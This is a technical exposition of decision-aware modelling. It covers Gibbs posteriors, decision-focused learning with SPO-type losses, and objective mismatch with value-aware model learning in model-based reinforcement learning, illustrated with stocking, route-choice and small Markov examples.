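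The same analysis applies to the choice of approximating family. In one of Plummer's examples, the exact posterior has four components in two pairs, with a correlation of 0.70 in one pair and 0.35 in the other. A family that represents only the stronger correlation has a KL(q‖p) of 0.07 nats, and a family that represents only the weaker one has 0.62. But if the task is to estimate half the squared sum of the weakly correlated pair under squared error loss, the best estimate is 1.35. The family with the higher divergence gives this estimate, while the family with the lower divergence gives 1, a regret of 0.12.

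A family can also reach the right action inefficiently. In another example, a family without correlations changes a variance instead, which takes twice as many nats as the most direct change to the posterior. Plummer treats the quantities in these calculations as known, but in practice the analyst has to estimate them, and G depends on the exact posterior, which was too hard to compute. The theory is therefore more useful for designing a family of approximations than for certifying that a particular approximation is good enough.

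### A wrong model stays wrong

Most of these methods are designed to find the action that is optimal under the exact posterior. That action can be bad if the model is misspecified. When the shop fits its normal model to thousands of periods of records, the posterior for the mean and standard deviation is narrow and easy to approximate, so d_L is close to zero. But the shop's regret under absolute error is still 4.3 dollars per period. Loss calibration cannot reduce this regret, because its standard of comparison is the posterior of the wrong model.

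Kuśmierczyk and colleagues' method for correcting decisions may be a partial exception. It combines the Bayesian model with direct optimization of predictive accuracy, which could also compensate for some errors in the model.

### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

A Gibbs posterior uses the loss earlier, in the update itself. Starting from a distribution π(θ), it gives each θ a weight proportional to

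π(θ)·exp(−w·[ℓ(θ, x₁) + … + ℓ(θ, xₙ)])

where ℓ(θ, x) is the loss from using θ when the outcome is x, and w is a positive number called the learning rate. With the log score as the loss and w = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. With another loss, the weights generally concentrate on the θ with the lowest true expected loss instead of the KL-closest model.

For the shop, θ can be the order quantity, with a loss of one dollar for each unsold unit or missed sale. As data accumulate, the Gibbs posterior concentrates around the true median of 69, and the shop needs no model of demand. If storage later becomes more expensive, the shop has to repeat the update with the new loss. Jewson describes how Wenxin Jiang and Martin Tanner applied this approach to classification by replacing the log-likelihood of a logistic regression with the number of misclassified cases. They proved that this improves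 predictions when the model is misspecified.

The difficulty is choosing the learning rate w, because a loss has no natural scale. A log-likelihood does have one, since a probability density must integrate to one. Jewson notes that multiplying the loss by a constant changes the posterior's width but not the θ on which it settles. With 10,000 periods of sales, the shop's estimate of the median would typically be off by about 1 unit, but with losses in dollars and w = 1, the Gibbs posterior has a standard deviation of only about 0.1. Measuring losses in cents makes it about ten times narrower.

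A learning rate of 0.01 per dollar would give the right width here, but that number depends on the unknown density of demand near the median. Several methods estimate w from the data, for example by matching the variation of the estimate across resampled datasets. If θ has several components, a single learning rate generally cannot give all of them the right width.

Lowering the learning rate can also help when the loss is still the log score. In the example where a normal model assumes a variance of 1 and the true variance is 9, a learning rate of w = 1/9 gives credible intervals with the right coverage. The lower rate widens the posterior without moving it, so the posterior still concentrates on the KL-closest model.

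### A rule for choosing, or a belief?

An ordinary posterior expresses what someone should believe about θ, given the model and the data. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, argue that a Gibbs posterior usually has no such meaning. They distinguish belief posteriors, which come from a joint probability model of parameters and data, from decision posteriors, which are rules for choosing θ at random after seeing the data. They prove that a Gibbs posterior is a belief posterior exactly when the loss has the form

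ℓ(θ, x) = −(1/w)·log p(x; θ) + c(x)

for some probability model p(x; θ) and some term c(x) that does not depend on θ.

If demand can be negative, the shop's loss has this form, with Grünwald's likelihood for absolute error as p(x; θ). The shop could therefore treat its Gibbs posterior as a belief, but only under a model of demand that it knows is wrong.

For other losses, no such model exists. McAlinn and Takanashi give the example of updating a scale parameter σ with the loss x²/(2σ²), which resembles the log score of a normal distribution but omits the term log σ. A larger σ has a smaller loss at every outcome except zero, so every nonzero observation favors a larger σ. No likelihood can have this property, because one density cannot be higher than another at almost every outcome when both integrate to one.

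The distinction affects what the starting distribution means. In a decision posterior, π is a default rule and need not express a belief. The Gibbs posterior is the distribution q that minimizes

(average total loss under q) + KL(q‖π)/w

so 1/w is the price of moving away from the default. At w = 0.01 per dollar, the shop accepts one more nat of divergence only if it reduces the total loss on past data by at least 100 dollars. With few data, the learning rate therefore has a large effect on how far the shop moves from its usual order.

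Without the KL term, the best rule would put all its probability on the θ with the lowest total loss. McAlinn and Takanashi note that the standard axioms of expected utility imply the same thing, because randomizing cannot beat the best single action. A Gibbs posterior that spreads its probability over several actions therefore needs a different justification. They justify it by requiring that updating in two steps give the same result as updating once, and that unrelated problems not influence each other's solutions. With some technical assumptions, including that the penalty belongs to a common class of divergences, these requirements leave KL divergence as the only possible penalty. The argument does not apply when the problems interact, as when two products compete for the same storage space.

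A decision posterior also lacks a standard measure of evidence for comparing models. Bayesians often compare models by their Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities the models assigned to the data. The corresponding ratio for two Gibbs posteriors uses the constants that make each posterior's weights sum to one. Suppose one analyst includes the shop's rent, a dollar per period, in the loss and another leaves it out. Their posteriors are identical because the rent does not depend on the order. But with w = 0.01 per dollar and 1,000 periods, their constants differ by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. McAlinn and Takanashi recommend comparing methods by how well they predict new data, using a score suited to the decision.

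## Training a model on the quality of its decisions

A shop that updates a Gibbs posterior over order quantities needs no model of demand. Decision-focused learning keeps the model but judges its parameters by the actions they lead to. The analyst still chooses a family of distributions and still takes the action that is best under the fitted member. Only the fitting criterion changes, from the likelihood of past data to the loss that the resulting action would have caused on those data. (Value-aware models apply the same idea to planning over many steps.)

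Elmachtoub and colleagues call one version integrated estimation-optimization. Let a(θ) be the action with the lowest expected loss under the model with parameter θ, and let x₁, …, xₙ be past outcomes. The method picks the θ that minimizes

(1/n)·[ℓ(a(θ), x₁) + … + ℓ(a(θ), xₙ)]

As data accumulate, this average approaches the true expected loss of a(θ). So under standard conditions, the estimate converges to the parameter whose action has the lowest regret in the family, rather than to the KL-closest parameter.

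Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, describes a related loss for problems in which costs are linear. A vector c lists unit costs that are unknown in advance, such as the travel times of roads, and an action a lists how much of each item to use, so the total cost is c·a. A model predicts ĉ from features such as the weather, and the decision maker takes the action a(ĉ) that minimizes ĉ·a. The "smart predict-then-optimize" (SPO) loss, which Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas introduced, is

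c·a(ĉ) − c·a(c)

The first term is the actual cost of the chosen action, and the second is the lowest cost possible in hindsight. Even the best model can have a positive average SPO loss, because nobody can predict c exactly. The second term does not depend on the prediction, so minimizing the average SPO loss is the same as minimizing the average actual cost. For linear costs, this minimization is integrated estimation-optimization.

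### A better fit that picks the worse road

In an example from Liu, a driver chooses between a road with a fixed cost of 1 and a road whose cost depends on a feature x between 0 and 8. The second road has the lower cost when x is above about 1. A least-squares line fitted to its cost stays above 1 until x = 4, so a driver who relies on that line takes the wrong road whenever x is between 1 and 4. Another line fits the costs much worse but crosses 1 at an x of about 1, so it leads to nearly optimal choices.

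A simple example reproduces both thresholds. Suppose x is uniform on [0, 8], and the second road takes 4.5 hours when x is below 1 and 0.5 hours otherwise. The least-squares line is 2.31 − 0.33x, which equals 1 at x = 4 and explains 33% of the variation in travel time. With this line, the driver's average trip takes 0.75 hours. The best-fitting line that equals 1 at x = 1 is 1.12 − 0.12x. It explains only 12% of the variation, but with this line the average trip takes 0.56 hours, the minimum possible.

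The least-squares line also responds to changes that do not affect which road the driver should take. If the second road took 5 hours longer when x is below 1, the right choice would be the same for every x, since the driver already avoids that road in those conditions. But the least-squares threshold would move from 4 to 4.8. With normal noise with a standard deviation of one hour, the KL divergence between the old and new travel times is large, about 1.6 nats, even though the right choices are the same.

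Liu also concludes that the driver should concentrate on collecting observations with x between 0 and 2, because they show where the second road becomes the better choice. Observations with x above 4 mostly improve the description of trips on which the choice is already clear.

The wrong choices come from combining least squares with a straight line. Because costs are linear, only the average travel time at each x matters. If the family included functions with a step, least squares would find the step at x = 1 and lead to the right choices.

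### Choices that jump

Neural networks and many other models learn by gradient descent, which changes each parameter in the direction that reduces the loss. By the chain rule, the effect of a parameter on the decision loss is

(change in loss per change in action) × (change in action per change in prediction) × (change in prediction per change in parameter)

The middle factor is a problem for training when the action is a choice from a list. A slightly different prediction usually leads to the same choice, so the factor is zero. Where two choices tie, the action jumps and the factor is undefined. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) explain in *Decision-Focused Learning* that the same problem affects all linear programs, which minimize a linear cost under linear constraints. Such a program always has a solution at one of the finitely many corners of the set of allowed actions.

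They illustrate the mismatch with a decision maker who can take only one of two items, worth 2.5 and 3. Predictions of 1.5 and 3 lead to the right item. Predictions of 2.5 and 2 have the same squared error but lead to the wrong item, for a loss of 0.5. Predictions of 0.5 and 3 have four times the squared error and still lead to the right item. The gradient of the decision loss does not indicate how to improve the prediction in any of these cases.

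One remedy is to smooth the decision. Suppose the driver is a company that sends a share s of its trucks down the uncertain road. Let ĝ be the predicted travel time on that road minus the time on the other. Without smoothing, the company minimizes ĝ·s, and s is either 0 or 1. Adding a penalty of (γ/2)·[s² + (1 − s)²] gives

s = 1/2 − ĝ/(2γ)

with s cut off at 0 and 1. The share now changes gradually while the predicted difference is smaller than γ, so gradient descent has something to follow. With a very small γ, the gradient is zero for most trips again, and with a large γ the company sends many trucks down a road it believes to be slower. Other methods add random noise to the prediction and average the resulting decisions, which also turns the jump into a slope.

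Another remedy replaces the SPO loss with one that is easier to minimize. Elmachtoub and Grigas's SPO+ loss is

max over a of [(c − 2ĉ)·a] + 2ĉ·a(c) − c·a(c)

SPO+ is never smaller than the SPO loss. The maximum in SPO+ is at least as large as its value at a(ĉ), and ĉ·a(c) is at least ĉ·a(ĉ) because a(ĉ) has the lowest predicted cost. Substituting a(ĉ) in both places therefore gives a lower bound on SPO+. The terms in ĉ cancel, leaving c·a(ĉ) − c·a(c), which is the SPO loss. SPO+ is also convex in the prediction, so following its slope downward leads toward a minimum even where the SPO loss is flat.

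For the two roads, let g and ĝ be the actual and predicted differences in travel time, positive when the uncertain road is slower. SPO+ is then max(0, |g| − 2ĝ) when the uncertain road is slower and max(0, |g| + 2ĝ) when it is faster. It is zero if the predicted difference has the right sign and is at least half the true size. In the version of the road example without noise, SPO+ approaches zero as the analyst makes a line through the crossing at x = 1 steeper. Minimizing SPO+ therefore leads to the right threshold, although the steep line is useless for predicting travel times.

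Minimizing SPO+ does not always minimize regret. Tan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization*, note that SPO+ is consistent under mild conditions on the distribution of costs, meaning that it leads to optimal decisions when data are unlimited and the model is unrestricted. A common condition is that costs vary symmetrically around their mean, which travel times often do not. Suppose the uncertain road saves half an hour on 80% of trips and adds three hours on the other 20%. It is 0.2 hours slower on average, so the driver should avoid it. But average SPO+ is lowest at a predicted difference of −0.25, which would lead the driver to take it. Least squares would predict the mean of 0.2 and lead to the right choice. Even when costs are symmetric, the guarantee does not cover restricted families such as straight lines, where likelihood fitting falls short.

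Training also takes more computation. Mandi and colleagues point out that the standard procedure solves the optimization problem for every observation on every pass through the data, which can be prohibitive for problems such as scheduling or routing.

### Stocking for rare high demand

An order quantity can vary continuously, so the stocking problem has no such jumps. Suppose again that demand is exponential with mean 100, each unsold unit costs 1 dollar, and each missed sale costs b dollars. The expected number of missed sales from an order of w is 100·e^(−w/100), and the expected number of unsold units is w − 100 + 100·e^(−w/100). The expected cost is therefore

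w − 100 + 100(b + 1)·e^(−w/100)

Setting the slope to zero gives a best order of 100·log(b + 1), and the lowest expected cost is the same number. Demand stays below this order with probability b/(b + 1). If the shop used the KL-closest normal, which has mean 100 and standard deviation 100, it would order that normal's b/(b + 1) quantile.

| Shortage cost b | Best order | Lowest cost | Order under the normal | True cost of that order | Extra cost |
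|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 69.3 | 100 | 73.6 | 6% |
| 9 | 230 | 230.3 | 228 | 230.3 | 0.01% |
| 19 | 300 | 299.6 | 264 | 306.5 | 2% |
| 999 | 691 | 690.8 | 409 | 1,982.6 | 187% |

The fit is the same in every row. At b = 9, the two distributions have almost the same 90th percentile, so the order based on the normal is close to the best one. At b = 999, the shop needs the 99.9th percentile, which the normal puts at 409. With that order, the shop runs out in 1.7% of periods instead of 0.1%, and its cost is nearly three times the minimum.

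Some members of the normal family do lead to the right order. A normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 191 has its 99.9th percentile at 691. Its KL divergence from the truth is 0.70 nats, compared with 0.42 for the closest normal. Over 1,000 periods, the closest normal's log-likelihood would be higher by about 285 nats, an overwhelming difference by any usual standard. Integrated estimation-optimization would still reject the closest normal because its order would have cost too much.

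The wider normal is no better as a general description of demand. A shop with b = 19 that used it would order 414 units and pay 16% more than necessary, compared with 2% more under the KL-closest normal. Past costs also don't determine a single normal, because every combination of mean and standard deviation with the same 99.9th percentile leads to the same order.

### How the ranking reverses

Elmachtoub and colleagues (2023) compare both methods with sample average approximation, which uses no model and picks the action with the lowest average loss on past data. When the model family is misspecified, estimate-then-optimize has at least as much lasting regret as the integrated method, which converges to the member of the family that gives the best decision. Sample average approximation has no lasting regret because no model family restricts its choice.

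When the family contains the truth, all three regrets go to zero. To compare how fast, Elmachtoub and colleagues multiply each regret by the number of observations n and study the limiting distribution. They prove that the ranking reverses. The limiting regret is least likely to exceed any given threshold with estimate-then-optimize and most likely with sample average approximation, though ties are possible. This result is stronger than a ranking of averages.

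The reason is that near the true parameter, regret is roughly quadratic in the estimation error. When the model is true, maximum likelihood has the smallest large-sample variance of any well-behaved estimator, by the Cramér–Rao bound. The integrated method uses less of the information in the data. In the stocking problem, it estimates a percentile directly from how many past demands exceeded the order, whereas fitting an exponential distribution by likelihood uses the size of every demand, through their average.

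The difference is large at b = 999. The table gives the average regret, in dollars per period, for a shop that fits an exponential or a normal distribution.

| Periods of data | Exponential, by likelihood | Exponential, by past cost | Normal, by likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26 | 718 | about 1,600 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 58 | about 1,300 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 5 | about 1,300 |

With 100 periods of data, the order with the lowest past cost is the highest demand on record, which is often far below 691. The exponential model lets the shop estimate rare demands from ordinary ones. This is a great advantage if demand is exponential, but it is dangerous if the assumption is wrong, as it was with the normal model.

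The middle column would be the same for a normal model fitted by past cost, because either family can produce any order. It would also be the same for sample average approximation. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that the integrated method and sample average approximation have the same limiting regret when parameters and actions correspond one to one. A correct model helps the integrated method only if the model restricts the actions, for example by tying the orders for several products together.

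For linear costs, likelihood-style fitting can have an even larger advantage. Tan and colleagues describe a result by Yichun Hu, Nathan Kallus and Xiaojie Mao, who showed that fitting first can make regret shrink at a faster rate than integrated training. The result requires that the model family be correct and that the best actions not be nearly tied too often. When near-ties are rare, a small prediction error usually does not change the action.

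### Mild misspecification

The 2023 theorems imply that, as n grows without limit, the ranking reverses if the model is wrong by any amount. Almost every model is slightly wrong, but a tiny misspecification may need an enormous n to matter, so likelihood may still be the better choice at smaller n.

Elmachtoub and colleagues address this in their 2025 article by deriving results for finite samples. The regrets are approximately

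likelihood: κ_L + Z/√n + G_L/n

integrated: κ_I + G_I/n

where κ_L and κ_I are the lasting regrets, Z is a normal variable with mean zero, and G_L and G_I are the random terms that dominate when the model is true. The integrated method has what the article calls a "universal double benefit." Its lasting regret is no larger, and it has no term in 1/√n. The KL-closest parameter generally lies on a slope of the true expected loss, so a small estimation error raises or lowers the regret in proportion. The integrated method's target is at the bottom of a valley, where a small error has only a quadratic effect.

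The last terms have no such ranking. When the misspecification is slight, G_L tends to be smaller than G_I, as it is for a true model. Likelihood then has a smaller chance of very large regret, up to an error that shrinks with the sample size. But with enough data, the likelihood method's regret will almost surely exceed any given threshold between κ_I and κ_L, while the integrated method's will almost surely stay below it. Elmachtoub and colleagues call the potential advantage of likelihood under misspecification "relatively minor."

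In the stocking problem, suppose a shop with b = 19 assumes exponential demand, and the true distribution differs just enough to leave likelihood with a lasting regret of 10 cents per period. With n periods of data, the average regret is about 0.10 + 450/n dollars with likelihood and 950/n dollars with the integrated method. Likelihood does better until the shop has about 5,000 periods of data, and by then both regrets are below a tenth of a percent of the total cost. If the lasting regret were 10 dollars, the integrated method would overtake likelihood after roughly 50 periods.

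### Experiments

Elmachtoub and colleagues tested their 2023 theorems on a seller of five products. True demand for product j is normal with mean 3j and standard deviation 1. Each leftover unit costs 1 and each missing unit costs 5. The model assumes a mean of jθ for product j, where θ is the only unknown parameter. When the model had the right standard deviations, likelihood did best and sample average approximation did worst with samples of 10 to 50 observations. When the model instead assumed standard deviations of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the ranking reversed at every sample size. The ranking reversed gradually as they moved the assumed standard deviations from the right values toward the wrong ones.

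The regrets with unlimited data can be calculated from the settings. The lowest possible total cost is about 7.5. Maximizing likelihood gives the correct θ of 3, but the inflated standard deviations lead the seller to order too much of the first four products, and the regret is about 7.6. The integrated method lowers θ to about 2.85. This reduces the excess orders but leaves too little stock of the fifth product, and the regret is still about 6.8. Adjusting θ alone cannot correct all five orders, so only about a tenth of the likelihood method's regret comes from the fitting criterion. The rest comes from the model family, and the seller would gain far more by estimating the standard deviations than by changing the criterion.

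Tan and colleagues study a robust variant of SPO that adds a quadratic penalty to the decision problem, like the one that split the trucks between two roads. Adding the penalty is equivalent to choosing the action that does best when the predicted costs are wrong in the worst possible way within some radius. A decision maker could add this protection after training a model with SPO+, but would then be training for one decision rule and using another. Their method, RSPO+, uses the robust rule both in training and in making decisions.

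They compared four methods on simulated shipping problems with 100 routes and 60 features. All four made linear predictions, while true costs were polynomials of degree one to four in the features, multiplied by random noise. They repeated each setting 20 times and measured how much the average cost exceeded the lowest cost possible in hindsight. With 80 observations, RSPO+, SPO+ and SPO+ with robust decisions performed similarly when true costs were linear. For degrees two to four, RSPO+ had the lowest median cost, and its lead grew with the degree, while least squares deteriorated most.

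At degree four, RSPO+ had its largest lead in the smallest samples, and the lead had mostly disappeared at 160 observations. It had a clear advantage over the other two SPO methods with 100 to 300 routes, but not with 50. Its decisions were better than those of SPO+, even though its cost predictions were less accurate.

These results support matching the training loss to the decision rule, but they are weaker evidence against least squares. Each method was trained on 70% of the sample, and the rest was used to choose its settings. With a sample of 80, least squares had 56 training observations to fit 60 coefficients per route. Its settings were also chosen by prediction error, while those of the other methods were chosen by decision cost. Some of its poor performance may come from overfitting or from how its settings were chosen, rather than from minimizing squared error.

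In portfolio problems with 80 features and 60 assets, RSPO+ had the lowest median loss at every sample size when returns were linear in the features. Least squares therefore does not always give the lowest loss in small samples, even when the model family is correct. Tan and colleagues also ran gradient descent directly on the robust decision loss, starting from the RSPO+ solution, which is possible because the penalty removes the jumps. Decisions improved at every sample size, mostly within the first ten steps, while prediction errors hardly changed.

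Tan and colleagues prove that RSPO+ can be relied on to find the right predictions when the penalty is below a threshold that depends on the problem. A larger penalty adds robustness, but above the threshold, training can converge to a predictor whose decisions remain suboptimal no matter how much data the analyst has.

### Choosing between likelihood and regret

Training on likelihood is better when the family is close to the truth, or when the events that decide the action are rare and the analyst has a good reason to extrapolate from common ones. It is also convenient when several people with different losses share a model. Training on regret is better when the analyst has plenty of relevant data, one stable loss, and a family that is visibly wrong but contains a member that leads to a good action. If no member does, as with the five products, a richer family or no model will help more.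 Elmachtoub and colleagues caution that a correct family with many parameters can be too hard to estimate from a small sample, in which case a simpler but wrong family may lead to better decisions.

The analyst can compare the methods on data that neither has used. To do this, the analyst fits one model by likelihood and another by past cost, finds the action that each leads to, and calculates each action's average cost on the held-out data. The difference between the two averages estimates the difference in regret, because the best possible cost, which is unknown, is subtracted from both and cancels.

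Such a test may need many observations. At b = 19, the orders of 264 and 300 differ in average cost by 6.9 dollars per period, but the difference in a single period has a standard deviation of about 162 dollars. The shop would need about 2,200 held-out periods before the average difference is typically twice its standard error. At b = 999, the orders of 409 and 691 differ by 1,292 dollars on average, with a standard deviation of about 16,000 dollars, so about 600 periods are enough. In about 18% of samples of 100 periods, demand never exceeds 409, so the smaller order is cheaper in every period.

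When the test is inconclusive, the shop can still base its choice on the size of the possible loss. At b = 19, using the normal model risks about 2% of its costs, so the shop may reasonably keep the model if it is useful for other purposes. At b = 999, it could examine the highest demands on record to judge whether a normal tail is plausible. The shop could rule out the normal model from a histogram long before it could do so by comparing costs. Switching to an exponential model also reduces regret far more quickly than refitting by past cost.

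Held-out costs are also too optimistic if the analyst uses them to choose among many models and then reports the chosen model's cost. Tan and colleagues avoid this by choosing settings on one part of the data and measuring the final costs on a separate test sample.

### What the method needs

The analyst has to know the loss before training, since a model trained for one shortage cost may perform poorly for another. Most methods also assume that the constraints are known. Mandi and colleagues restrict their survey to problems where only the objective is uncertain, because a wrongly predicted constraint can lead to an action that cannot be carried out. The loss from such an action is undefined unless the action can be corrected afterwards.

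The data must also be sufficient to calculate what other actions would have cost. If the shop records demand, it can calculate the past cost of any order. If it records only sales, then like the airline it cannot tell how much more it would have sold after running out. Similarly, the driver learns the travel time only on the road taken. Liu notes that when the analyst only partly observes costs, minimizing the average actual cost is no longer equivalent to minimizing the SPO loss. The analyst could estimate the missing costs with another model, but the decisions would then depend on that model's accuracy.

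Decision-focused learning can therefore correct misplaced accuracy but, as in the straight-line example, it does not make up for poor coverage.

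## Models of dynamics used for planning

A robot balancing a pole makes hundreds of choices, and each one changes the state in which it makes the next. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent handles such problems by learning a model of dynamics, p̂(s′|s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. It plans by simulating many action sequences in the model and choosing the one with the highest predicted reward. The agent acts on the plan, refits the model with the new data, and plans again. Most agents fit the model by maximum likelihood on single steps, which leads to the KL-closest model of one-step dynamics.

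A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value V(s) is the expected total reward from state s onward, where a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γᵗ and the discount γ is slightly below one.

### How one-step errors grow

The planner feeds each predicted state back into the model to get the next one, so errors accumulate. Suppose an uncontrolled pole's angle grows by 10% per step and the model predicts 11%. The predicted angle is 0.9% too large after one step and 57% too large after 50. By then the simulation may also have reached states that the data don't cover.

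To bound the error in a policy's value, suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the model's one-step total variation error is at most ε in every state. Let V̂ be the policy's value in the model. Then

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ·(E_p[V(s′)] − E_p̂[V(s′)]) + γ·E_p̂[V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The first term is the error from one wrong step. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so this term is at most γε/(1 − γ). The second term passes the remaining error on to the next state, where the same equation applies. Adding up the errors from all steps gives

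|V − V̂| ≤ γε/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 99, while the highest possible value is 100. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing about the long-run value of using a model accurate to within 1% at every step.

The bound is about twice the true worst-case error, which is still large. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step forever, but in the model it has a 1% chance per step of breaking down permanently. Its true value is 100, and its value in the model is 50.3. No model with the same one-step error can produce a larger error in value, because one can pair the real and simulated paths so that they still agree after t steps with probability at least 0.99ᵗ.

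By Pinsker's inequality, guaranteeing a value error below 1 would require a KL divergence of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats per step. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) quotes a version of the bound with a second term, which grows with the divergence between the planner's policy and the policy that collected the data. Keeping this term small means staying close to the data-collecting policy, although the purpose of planning is to improve on it.

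### Likelihood and reward in the 2020 experiments

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the problem "objective mismatch" in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. It arises when an agent trains its model to predict single steps but uses it to earn reward, since the two goals may be only weakly related.

They tested this on two simulated tasks. In cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in half cheetah it makes a two-legged figure run. They trained 1,000 models for cartpole and 2,400 for half cheetah with PETS, an algorithm that fits neural networks by likelihood and uses them to plan. For each model, they measured the average reward over ten trials and the log-likelihood on three kinds of data. The table gives the correlation between log-likelihood and reward.

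| Data for measuring likelihood | Cartpole | Half cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert runs | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Runs by the learning agent | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| States and actions from the whole space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

The near-zero correlation for cartpole in the last row is easy to explain, since a model can be wrong about states that the controller never visits. The correlation of 0.07 for expert half cheetah runs is harder to interpret. Rewards in those runs fell into two clusters because the simulated cheetah sometimes failed early and could not recover.

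The way Lambert and colleagues measured likelihood partly explains its weak correlation with reward. The correlation rose slightly when they computed likelihood on unbroken stretches of a run instead of shuffled single steps, possibly because one outlier can dominate a shuffled batch. Their cartpole agent reached its maximum reward of about 180 well before the likelihood stopped improving.

In one experiment, they used the optimizer CMA-ES to alter a trained cartpole model so that the agent's reward fell but the likelihood didn't. They changed only the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters. Reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood on validation data rose slightly. This shows that likelihood can't be used to distinguish a good model from a bad one here. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces a bad one, since CMA-ES was searching for it.

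As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues weighted each training example in proportion to e^(−d), where d is its distance from an expert's path through the task. This improved cartpole control when the training set was small but made results more variable when it was large. Training only on examples very close to the path made control worse, because the agent's random search for actions sometimes took it off the path, where the model had no data. The method also requires the expert's path, which an agent usually doesn't have. Weighting by reward would avoid this, but they warn that it would neglect the states an agent must pass through before reaching any reward.

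### What later work found

Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers that proposed remedies. Several keep the weighting idea but base the weights on the agent's current policy instead of the expert's path. One method, transition occupancy matching, gives more weight to transitions that the current policy is likely to produce. On simulated robot tasks, it learned from fewer trials and reached higher rewards than a standard method trained with unweighted likelihood.

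Weighting can't help with states that are missing from the data. RAMBO, a method for agents that must learn from a fixed dataset, fits the model by likelihood while also training it to predict low values along the planner's simulated paths. The likelihood term keeps the predictions close to the truth where there are data, so the model becomes pessimistic mainly where there are none. Wei and colleagues describe tests on four simulated robot tasks in which RAMBO had the best overall results of the methods compared.

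Other methods change how far ahead the model has to predict. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) uses a Gibbs posterior that replaces the one-step likelihood with losses on multi-step predictions. This trains the model on the kind of prediction the planner needs, without tying it to a particular reward.

How much the mismatch matters depends on the task. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that it is often acceptable for an agent with a single task, because the model then needs to fit only the states the agent visits, but becomes critical when the environment changes. In a small example in an appendix to the 2020 article, Lambert and colleagues moved the cart's goal away from the center, and control got worse the farther they moved it, since most of the data came from positions near the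 center.

The same mismatch affects how researchers evaluate newer world models, which can predict whole video frames. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) criticizes these evaluations for often relying on image-quality scores, which don't necessarily reflect how well an agent could plan with the model.

### Value-aware model learning

In the equation for V − V̂, each wrong step matters only through the difference E_p[V(s′)] − E_p̂[V(s′)]. Bounding this difference by total variation allows for the worst possible V. Value-aware model learning, which Amir-massoud Farahmand and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalizes the difference directly. Its loss is the average over the data of

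max over V in 𝒱 of (E_p[V(s′)] − E_p̂[V(s′)])²

where 𝒱 is a chosen class of value functions. The maximum is there because the agent doesn't know the true V in advance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that errors in features that affect no function in 𝒱 carry no penalty. A model trained this way can ignore the clouds in a robot's camera image, whereas a likelihood-trained model has to predict them.

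Suppose 𝒱 contains every function that changes by at most C per unit of distance between states. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts a proof that the maximum then equals C²·W₁². W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If a model always puts the cart a millimeter too far to the left, W₁ is one millimeter, while the KL divergence can be infinite.

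Finding the worst V at every training step is difficult, so Farahmand's later version, IterVAML, uses the agent's current estimate of the value function instead. DeepMind's MuZero, which plays Go and chess, trains its model with a related loss.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ask which models are interchangeable for a planner. Many planning algorithms repeatedly apply the Bellman operator of a policy π to a function v of the state:

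T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ·v(S′)]

Here π chooses the action A, r is the expected reward, and the model determines the next state S′. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱 if they give the same T_π v for every π in Π and v in 𝒱. To train a model, Grimm and colleagues minimize

Σ_π Σ_v ‖T_π v − T̃_π v‖

where T̃_π is the operator under the learned model and ‖·‖ measures the size of the difference across states.

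As the set of policies Π and the set of functions 𝒱 grow, fewer models qualify, and with all policies and all functions only the true model is left. But the sets can often be small. A model that is right for several functions is also right for every weighted sum of them, so if an agent can only represent values as weighted sums of ten features, those ten features are enough for 𝒱. With finitely many actions, Π needs only one policy for each action, which always takes that action.

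### Three states and one parameter

Their article includes a small example in which maximum likelihood misses a value-equivalent model in its own family. An agent earns 1 whenever it lands in state 1. From states 2 and 3, every action leads to state 1. From state 1, the agent chooses between actions a and b, which lead to the three states with different probabilities. The model family has one parameter θ per action and gives the three probabilities as

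(1 − θ)/2, θ, (1 − θ)/2

The likelihood is highest when θ equals the true probability of moving to state 2. The family then splits the remaining probability equally between states 1 and 3, whether or not that is correct. But states 2 and 3 have the same value, since both lead directly to state 1, so planning requires only the probability of staying in state 1. A value-equivalent model chooses θ so that (1 − θ)/2 equals that probability, which is possible whenever the probability is at most 1/2.

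Suppose the true probabilities are those in the first row.

| | Action a leads to 1, 2, 3 | Action b leads to 1, 2, 3 | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | a |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | b |
| Value equivalent | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | a |

The agent earns a reward in 67% of steps if it always takes action a and in 62.5% if it always takes action b. The maximum likelihood model leads it to choose b, and more data would not change this. For action a, that model's KL divergence from the truth is 0.15 nats. The value-equivalent model's divergence is infinite because it assigns zero probability to a move that happens 40% of the time, yet it gives the right value for every policy.

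Grimm and colleagues also consider an action a that stays in state 1 with probability 0.6, which the family can't represent. Minimizing their loss gives 0.5, the closest available probability, which is still above b's 0.4, so the agent chooses correctly. Maximum likelihood again gives 0.3.

The model family causes the problem, as it did in the one-shot decisions of the previous section. With a second free parameter per action, maximum likelihood would find all three probabilities.

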